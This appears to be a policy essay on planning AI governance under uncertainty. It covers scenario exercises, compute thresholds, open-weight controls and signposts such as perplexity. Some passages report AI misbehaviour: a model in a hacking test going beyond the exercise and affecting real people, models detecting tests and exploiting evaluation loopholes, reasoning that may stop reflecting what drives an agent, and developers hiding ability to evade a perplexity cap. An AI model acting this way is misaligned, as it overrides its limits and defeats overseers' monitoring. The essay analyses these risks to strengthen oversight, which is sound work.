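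The group also found a fault in its own plan. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that neither country could verify the other's compliance, because much of the technology needed did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made verification a higher priority for the present. Scoring the plan in a table would probably not have revealed this fault, because it was in the order of events.

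A story can also mislead because it follows one path, and people tend to think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, as the AI Futures Project itself warns. The writer also decides how everyone behaves, and one reader objected that leaders often act on pride or whim, citing American tariffs. Being able to write a good story about a policy is therefore a minimal test, but a proposal that fails it needs more work.

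### Rehearsing a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, players make some of the decisions that a scenario's writer would otherwise make for them. Rich Girven reports that RAND has run 52 sessions of its "Day After AGI" exercises, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. At two hours a session, the total works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

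Players usually act as the US president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

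The players' responses depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to shut down networks quickly. It would be hard to do both, so faster ways to trace an attack would be valuable. The players also chose measures that made sense whoever was responsible: stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles.

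This is useful evidence about what officials would want in a crisis, although 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. It doesn't show which policies work best, and Smith and colleagues leave that judgment to later analysis. The scenarios are set only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world much like today's. This one also starts after prevention has failed, which draws attention to emergency powers and away from measures that might have prevented the attack.

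The other exercises have also produced lists of missing capabilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise in which China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have it already. Girven says that players across six runs wanted a credible way to check such technical claims. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A central question remained whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

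RAND has also run table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each session (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

Sarma and colleagues defend the focus on severe crises, saying that plans for hard cases often produce tools that also help in easier ones. This is probably true of better communication between agencies, but less true of a power to shut down data centres, which a government could misuse or apply by mistake in a future where AI never becomes dangerous. An exercise about a false alarm would test that power better than another exercise about a catastrophe.

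### The search for "no-regrets" actions

About 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met at the US Capitol in September 2025 to look for actions that would be worth taking however AI develops. The results appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The Federation, a nonprofit policy group, offers six options for the US government:

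- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with signs to watch for
- the government's own capacity to test AI systems
- war games and contingency plans
- secure channels through which developers can report incidents and emerging risks
- a central office to coordinate the government's work on AI risk
- closer coordination with allies

This overlaps considerably with the RAND exercises, since both groups wanted plans, technical expertise and better contact with AI companies. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the groups are not independent, because RAND experts also attended the meeting. The Federation also did not score its options against a set of futures.

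"No-regrets" is also too strong a term. If a testing office found nothing alarming for twenty years, planners would count some regret, because the government could have saved the money. The participants seem to have wanted measures with small regrets, which is more realistic and still useful.

### Which policies perform acceptably

The table rates eight measures against the three main uncertainties. The ratings are judgments based on the scoring, stories and exercises above. "Holds" means a measure is still useful, "weak" means it does much less than its supporters hope, "fails" means it does almost nothing, and "harmful" means it could make matters worse.

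| Measure | Takeoff | Distribution | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Holds if they are in place before a fast takeoff | Holds, but a single dominant company may deny them access | Holds if they keep their knowledge current |
| Incident reporting | Weak in a fast takeoff, when the first serious incident may come too late to learn from | Fails for people who run downloaded models privately | Holds if the law defines incidents broadly |
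| Cyber defence | Holds, though attackers may pull ahead in a fast takeoff | Holds, and matters most when many people have capable models | Holds |
| Verification technology | Fails if it isn't ready before a fast takeoff | Holds with a few large developers; fails with many small ones | Fails if training needs few chips |
| Safety research | Holds if it starts early; harmful if it mainly helps companies race | Weak where users can remove safeguards | Weak if new systems work very differently |
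| Liability | Holds in a stall or steady progress; fails in a fast race | Fails against developers who are anonymous, abroad or bankrupt | Holds |
| Compute-based rules | Weak in a fast takeoff if the rules change slowly; harmful in a stall if they burden ordinary developers | Weak as older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce | Weak with longer reasoning; fails after a cheap breakthrough |
| Controls on open weights | Holds in a fast takeoff by buying time; harmful in a stall if they block useful models | Fails if developers abroad publish anyway; harmful if they entrench one leader | Fails if small groups can train their own models |

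Technical staff and cyber defence have the best record in the table. In the futures that suit them least, they mostly do too little or cost more than necessary, and a later government can correct either mistake. They still need an early start. CFG notes that security clearances can take 6 to 18 months, which is two to six doublings if AI ability doubles every three months. CFG also cites, as a warning, a Dutch government advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI. The report appeared three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention language models. Britain, by contrast, hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months. Such hires may favour their former employers, so CFG recommends rules on conflicts of interest.

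An AI system that defends a power grid against cyberattacks becomes a target itself. This risk is a reason to test the system constantly and keep manual backups, but not to go without it.

Incident reporting and safety research also perform acceptably, though with more reservations. Reporting is cheap and helps governments notice problems that no test predicted. The Federation's participants pointed out that it works best when companies can report without fear of punishment. Liability can discourage reporting, because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep quiet. Legislators could reduce this conflict by limiting the use of incident reports in court.

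Safety research is worth funding in every future, but its results may no longer apply if the AI paradigm changes. CFG also notes that safety research often gives companies a competitive advantage, which is welcome in a plateau but less so in a race. Governments could favour work that helps people inspect and control AI systems over work that mainly makes products more reliable.

Verification technology is more of a gamble. A workable treaty could depend on it, and it takes years to develop, so starting early makes sense even if it is never needed in most futures. But methods that track large numbers of chips will not find a small laboratory with a new technique, and they could increase distrust if governments use them on only one side. Liability is a reasonable supplement in calmer futures, with the advantage that courts can award damages regardless of how the AI works.

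Compute-based rules and controls on open weights do not hold up if they are fixed permanently. CFG suggests raising the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, now 10^25 operations, as frontier models use more computing. This would spare ordinary developers if AI progress plateaus, but it would exempt even more of the dangerous models if a breakthrough let developers build them with much less computing. No single threshold suits both futures, so a regulator would need other tests to decide which models to cover.

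Controls on open weights also work better in some futures than in others. They are more useful when only a few developers can build a dangerous model and governments can regulate all of them. In other futures, they may offer little protection while removing one of the main checks on the leading companies. Governments therefore need to base the controls on what a particular model can do and how soon others could match it.

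### Whether robust lists keep only bland measures

Hardly anyone opposes better cyber defence or more experts in government, and a critic could say that this is why such measures end up on lists of robust policies. A selection process that drops anything that could do harm in some future will tend to drop the measures strong enough to stop a catastrophe. For example, it might drop a ban on publishing dangerous models because the ban would annoy people if AI progress plateaued, but keep another research grant because nobody would object to it.

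The objection is partly right. CFG acknowledges that it preferred robust, practical options to those that suit only some scenarios or face heavy political opposition. This preference shows in its treatment of open-weight models. It recommends research to make these models safe to publish, partly to reduce the pressure for restrictions, but concedes that this may be technically impossible and that failure would force a choice between dangerous models and restrictive rules. Funding the research is sensible, but it postpones that choice.

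Robust lists can include ambitious measures, which weakens the objection. CFG's list, for example, also includes an EU capital markets framework that it rates as politically difficult. Some mild measures also make stronger ones possible. The AI Futures Project could not write a believable pause scenario without verification technology, and a government can't enforce limits on dangerous models if nobody on its staff can recognise one.

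The better remedy is to test packages of measures instead of single ones, and to test them against a minimum standard. A measure can do some good in every future and still leave the world in an unacceptable state. Suppose the minimum is that no amateur can get step-by-step help with a biological weapon. Technical staff, incident reporting, cyber defence and safety research can't guarantee that in any of the five futures. Adding access restrictions and controls on open weights might achieve it in the runaway leader future, where only one company has the model. The restrictions should apply only to models that are dangerous or close to it, so that they impose little burden in the long plateau.

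If a breakthrough makes the dangerous model cheap to build, even this package fails, because small groups can build it themselves. None of the eight measures prevents that. The biological surveillance that Shenk and colleagues' participants wanted would still limit the damage, since it can detect an outbreak whoever built the model. But it wouldn't keep amateurs from getting help, so the committee would have to change its minimum or find a way to keep the breakthrough from spreading. Some strategists would put more weight on surviving such failures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), for example, gives avoiding disaster priority over restricting the pace of AI.

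## Putting measures in sequence and keeping options open

A package of measures that meets the minimum today may fall short after the next change in how developers build or release AI, so a planner would ask how long each measure will last and what could replace it. The flood planners' map can help answer these questions because it shows one measure taking over before another stops working. The map also separates conditions from dates, which matters even more for AI because the same condition could arrive in six months or in ten years, depending on takeoff.

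| Measure | Objective | Stops working when | What can follow | What to prepare now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on training compute | Pick out models that need scrutiny before anyone has tested them | Capability comes from cheaper training or from computing at the time of use | Duties based on tested capability; monitoring of large-scale use | Tests that a regulator can run; record-keeping by cloud companies |
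| Reading models' written reasoning | Catch an AI agent planning harm before it acts | The reasoning no longer reflects what drives behaviour | Monitoring of actions; tools that inspect a model's internal activity | Research on those tools; tighter limits on what agents can reach |
| Restricting access to model weights | Keep dangerous abilities among users whom the developer can supervise | Comparable weights are public | Defences that assume anyone may have the ability | Software repairs; biological surveillance |
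| Testing before release | Find dangerous abilities before the public can use them | The main risk arises inside the laboratory | Tests and controls that start during training | Inspectors with access to unreleased models; secure places to test |
| Chip export controls | Limit how much advanced computing a rival has | The rival has its own supply | A verified agreement with the rival | Ways to count chips and check their use |

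A measure can be worth keeping after its tipping point. A compute threshold that misses some dangerous models still helps a regulator decide which models to examine first, but the regulator can no longer rely on it alone.

### Compute thresholds

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing severe risks. Regulators like such thresholds because they can apply them before a model exists, and because the thresholds exempt nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues on the same grounds for a threshold of 10^26, which only a few companies could reach, once or twice a year.

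The EU's threshold has already passed its tipping point as a measure of capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates how much compute developers used to train each model.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
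| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is below the threshold but scores far above GPT-4, which is over it. It scores about the same as GPT-5 and Grok 4, which used roughly 11 and 86 times as much computing. Epoch labels its estimates for those two models speculative, but the estimates behind the GPT-4 comparison are firmer.

Developers can also get around a threshold by using more computing after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four routes: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and letting a model do much more work on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the EU, US and British thresholds that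 Ansari reviews attaches any duty to this later computing.

The EU's threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision that would also let developers rebut the presumption. But if Epoch's estimate is right, a threshold of 10^26 would not cover GPT-5 either.

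A better successor keeps the threshold as a first filter and bases the serious duties on what a model can do. Regulators could add some supervision of how people use models, for instance by having cloud companies identify large customers and keep records. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15. These mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a capable state, and they mostly can't supervise people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

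### Reading models' reasoning

AI agents usually write out some reasoning before they act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, describes a common safeguard in which a second AI model reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop it before it does harm. The safeguard works only while the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent. If a developer rewards harmless-looking reasoning, for example, a model may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does.

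Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chain-of-thought monitoring was imperfect and might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map the ways oversight could degrade. By December 2026 AISI also had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

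The tipping point therefore looks close, although those results concern monitoring in general and not only written reasoning. Unlike with sea level rise, developers partly control when the tipping point comes. They can slow the decline by choosing training methods that keep reasoning honest and readable, even if other methods are a little cheaper.

### Restricting access to weights

Current evidence suggests that this measure lasts only a few months for each model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

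*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the true lag could be longer, because companies may have reached those scores earlier with private models.

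The delay also seems to be longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI put the gap at four to seven months.

The four-month period starts again with each new frontier model. Like the short-lived measure on the Dutch sample map, the restriction is useful mainly because it provides time to act. Defenders can repair a lot of vulnerable software in four months if they get early access to the model. If nobody uses the time, the restriction mostly postpones the harm.

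### Testing before release

Testing a model before release can't fully protect the public if the model can cause harm during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a case. AISI had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and in some runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Better containment would have helped, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which is no longer its standard practice.

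Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

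For some cyber risks, then, testing before release has already reached its tipping point. The next measure is to test and contain a model before its developer uses it internally, and the law has started to move in that direction. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers' published frameworks to cover internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may also apply to models that a company never releases.

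### Chip export controls

The nearness of this tipping point is the hardest to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days does not show that the controls have failed, because a Chinese developer could get that close with imported or stockpiled chips, or with methods that need fewer chips. A government cannot tell from a model's score where the chips came from, so to watch this condition it has to track how many chips rival factories can produce and how good they are. In 2025, Barnett and Scher listed how long a country would need to make its own AI chips among their open research questions.

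More efficient training could make the controls ineffective even if the rival never builds a factory, and Kimi K2.5 suggests that the efficiency gains could be large. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues in partial reply that researchers need computing power to discover efficient methods. Some discoveries require training large models, so a shortage of chips may slow this kind of progress too. But a shortage would do little to stop a rival from copying methods others have published.

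### A pathway from transparency to a joint limit

One sequence of measures might start with transparency rules, move on to required safeguards, and end with a limit that several governments adopt together and can verify.

Transparency rules let outsiders see how companies manage severe risks. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, although the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. These rules are no longer enough when a model could do severe harm that the developer's published plan would not prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Companies tended to promise to develop protections instead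 of specifying them, so a government that waits for a dangerous model may find that the developer's plan contains no safeguard to enforce.

The route then switches to required safeguards, where a regulator can keep a model off the market until specified protections are in place. The EU gained much of the necessary power on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But this step needs years of preparation, and the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

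Technical standards have taken longer still. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, for which it relies on a code of practice. If it requested them now and they took as long, the first would arrive in 2030.

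Requiring safeguards stops working when no known safeguard is good enough for the next model, or when developers elsewhere build it without them. The route then moves to the joint limit, which needs the most preparation. Governments would first have to decide what to limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Training Kimi K2.5, which anyone can already download, took more compute than the lowest limit would allow.

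They would also need a way to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime can independently verify, by technical means, the amount of computing a developer reports. On Ansari's readiness scale, a mechanism takes roughly two to three years to be ready if the technology exists but needs integration, and five to ten if key components are missing.

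Some of the political and legal groundwork has begun. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the United States opposes international regulation. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety.

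Whether the main powers would accept a joint limit is separate from whether they could enforce one. Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development an "Off Switch", and argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want those means in place. They also sketch how a national AI project or a standoff over sabotage could lead to an Off Switch. Preparation that helps on several routes is a better investment than preparation that helps on only one.

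This sequence suits steady progress better than a fast takeoff, in which advances in AI could make transparency rules and required safeguards inadequate within months. Officials therefore have to begin work on verification while transparency rules are still enough. They also need a way to skip ahead in the sequence, such as a legal power to order a temporary halt before the permanent safeguards are ready.

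### What an open option is worth

Preparing for a limit wastes money if the limit is never needed. An invented example shows when the expense is still justified. Suppose a government will learn in three years whether a joint limit is necessary. Preparing to verify the limit would cost 5 units today, and imposing it in three years would cost another 20. The government could instead impose a cruder limit today at a total cost of 30. If a limit is necessary and the government can't impose one, the damage is 100.

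| Choice today | Cost if no limit is needed | Cost if a limit is needed | Expected cost at a 20 percent chance of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Prepare, then decide | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| Impose a limit now | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If preparation were free, the second choice would have an expected cost of 4, which is 16 less than the best alternative. This difference is the option value, the most the government should pay to be able to decide later. Preparation costs only 5, so it is worth buying.

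The option's value depends on the government learning something in those three years and acting on it. If it learned nothing, it would face the same choice with the same 20 percent chance, and at these odds the option would be worth nothing. Suppose that in 30 percent of the cases where a limit is needed, the government prepares but fails to impose it in time. The cost in those cases is 105, which raises the expected cost of preparing from 9 to 13.8.

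Even with that failure rate, preparing is the cheapest choice if the chance of need is between about 9 and 57 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 15 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could therefore support the same preparation.

### Choices that close off later ones

Planners call it lock-in when an early decision removes later options. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example in AI. A developer that holds a model back for six months can still publish the weights afterwards, but once it publishes them it can't take them back, and users can fine-tune away the model's safeguards.

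The case for holding back a model is strongest when it is the first to reach a dangerous level of capability. By the time a fifth model reaches that level, a competitor may be about to publish an equally capable one, in which case holding back would delay access to that capability by only a few weeks.

Restrictions can cause lock-in too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. If a government banned open weights for ten years, projects like this might have lost their staff and funding by the time it reconsidered, and the few remaining AI companies would be in a strong position to oppose repeal. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and declined it. It can still adopt one later, but a later ban would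 not affect models published by then.

Rules can also become fixed when nobody uses the power to change them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds, and notes that the Commission can update the EU's threshold without full approval from the Parliament. Yet in April 2026, more than eight months after Bertuzzi reported the French and German push, the Commission had not committed to an update, and developers still faced the same threshold.

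Chip controls give a rival a reason to build its own supply, which gradually removes the option of bargaining with access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme, but that offer is attractive only while the chips are scarce. A government that hopes to trade chips for a verified agreement should try before its rival can do without them.

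### What to do now, preserve and hold back

The first group contains actions that take years to prepare or are useful on several routes. Governments can start now by hiring and training evaluators, requesting standards for general-purpose models and funding ways to verify computing use. They can also require developers to test models before using them internally.

The options to preserve are those that will disappear unless someone protects them. The ability to read a model's reasoning is the most urgent, because developers can lose it through ordinary design decisions without intending to. They could agree to check how each new training method affects monitoring before they adopt it. Other options to preserve include the choice not to publish a model near a dangerous level, the bargaining power that scarce chips provide, and the Commission's power to revise its threshold.

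Bans on publishing particular models, orders to stop training and the joint limit itself belong in reserve, at least on this pathway. They could do a lot of damage if the danger never comes, and a government that keeps its options open can still adopt them later. But holding them in reserve means being able to carry them out, so officials have to draft the legal powers, decide who may use them and rehearse the first few days in advance. Otherwise they will have to work all this out during the crisis.

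## Choosing the indicators to watch

A government that keeps in reserve an order to stop training has to recognize when to issue it. It usually can't observe the condition that would justify the order directly, because no instrument can measure whether the next model will be too dangerous for the known safeguards. Officials therefore have to choose signposts, which are indicators that tend to change with that condition, and set a trigger for each.

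### What makes a good signpost

Flood planners look for an indicator that is measurable and reliable, gives early warning, and will convince the people who have to act. These qualities often conflict. For example, a record flood convinces everyone, but peak flows are too erratic to be a reliable indicator.

In *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, Lawrence, Bell and colleagues (2020) advise New Zealand's councils on choosing indicators. The signal they tested for river flooding was right more often than not, but they considered it too unreliable to justify an investment by itself. They recommend combining physical signals with social, economic and cultural ones, and checking how each would behave in different scenarios.

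A signpost that would look the same in two futures can't help a government choose between the different policies they call for. For example, AI capabilities could plateau because of technical limits or because of an international agreement. To tell which, a government has to watch something other than capability, such as whether developers are still trying to train larger models.

AI signposts also need to be hard to game, which is not a concern with a tide gauge. A developer that must delay a product at a certain score has a strong incentive to influence that score, and can do so through its choice of test, training data or staff to survey. Even if the developer is honest, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

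### Takeoff

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the index behind the comparison of GPT-4 with Kimi K2.5, is probably the best public measure of how fast AI is improving. Analysts can use it to compare two models that never took the same test, because Epoch combines the benchmark results using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k. Software finds the values that best fit all the known results, using a formula like this:

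expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 scores 50 percent. A model at 150 scores 88 percent, one at 160 scores 95 percent, and one at 170 scores 98 percent. The last ten points of ability add just three percentage points to the score, so the index works only as long as Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks.

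According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, accelerated by 40 percent in October of that year. It is reassuring that two different measures both show an acceleration, though they differ on its size and date. But Epoch compared about two years of data after the change with two years before it, so the method is slow to warn of a change in trend, even if it is good for confirming one.

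The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more basic objection. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not necessarily how much better, since a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If so, a 15-point gain this year may not represent the same improvement as a 15-point gain two years ago. Officials can rely on the order in which the index ranks models, but should treat a change in how fast the index rises as a reason to look at other evidence.

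A more direct signpost for takeoff is how much AI contributes to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate their computing power. It includes internal Anthropic figures. Earlier in 2026, the company disclosed that its Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code it adds to its own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*.

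That figure suggests that takeoff is well under way, but Anthropic also says its research is not yet going twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both can be true. For example, if writing code takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI removes 80 percent of that work, the whole job takes 68 percent as long, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as fast. The speed of research is the better signpost because it could still rise a great deal, whereas the share of code written by AI can't rise much further.

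Speed is harder to measure, and developers hold most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. A few people's moods can change the result of a survey that small, and all the respondents work for the company that the result would constrain.

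METR later had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments and the public to take METR's word for its conclusions.

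METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day, 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders learned this 16 weeks after 15 July, which is longer than the recent doubling time in *TasteVal*. Public tests like *TasteVal* don't depend on a developer's private data, but they measure AI on a few set problems rather than in a working laboratory.

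### The dispute over perplexity

Another proposed measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text, before later training teaches it to reason or follow instructions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as someone guessing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

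OpenAI reports its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its private code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be.

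He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws because it also falls when people or AI systems find more efficient training methods.

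Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but objected that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. In one of his comparisons, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The later o3 has roughly the same loss and scores 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

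Kaplan worries that a cap on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. They could also spend the time finding better training methods to use when the cap is lifted or broken.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted a model to 19 open-weight reasoning systems released between January 2025 and July 2026, using perplexity and release date to predict each system's score on Epoch's index. Among systems with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent) would have continued under a cap. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, or to a world in which a cap leads developers to put all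 their effort into other methods.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. This difference is about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough, but it comes entirely from how the models divide the text. Analysts can fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

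Gaming is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it complies with any lower limit on perplexity. An inspector would notice this trick, but developers could find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. Even then, auditors may be unable to tell whether an unusual training method is a trick or a real improvement.

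They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, if a third party judges compliance. That seems right, and Kaplan's objection doesn't count against it, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Deciding who does the measuring is a bigger problem. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post discusses independent testers and evaluators based inside the companies. Each company now tests its models on its own private code, so nobody else can check the results.

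### Paradigm

Kaplan's objection also suggests a good use for perplexity. If capability rises while perplexity stays flat, the gains must come from something other than pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that OpenAI's perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone watching only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in those years, but could have seen the shift from larger training runs to reasoning by comparing it with a capability index.

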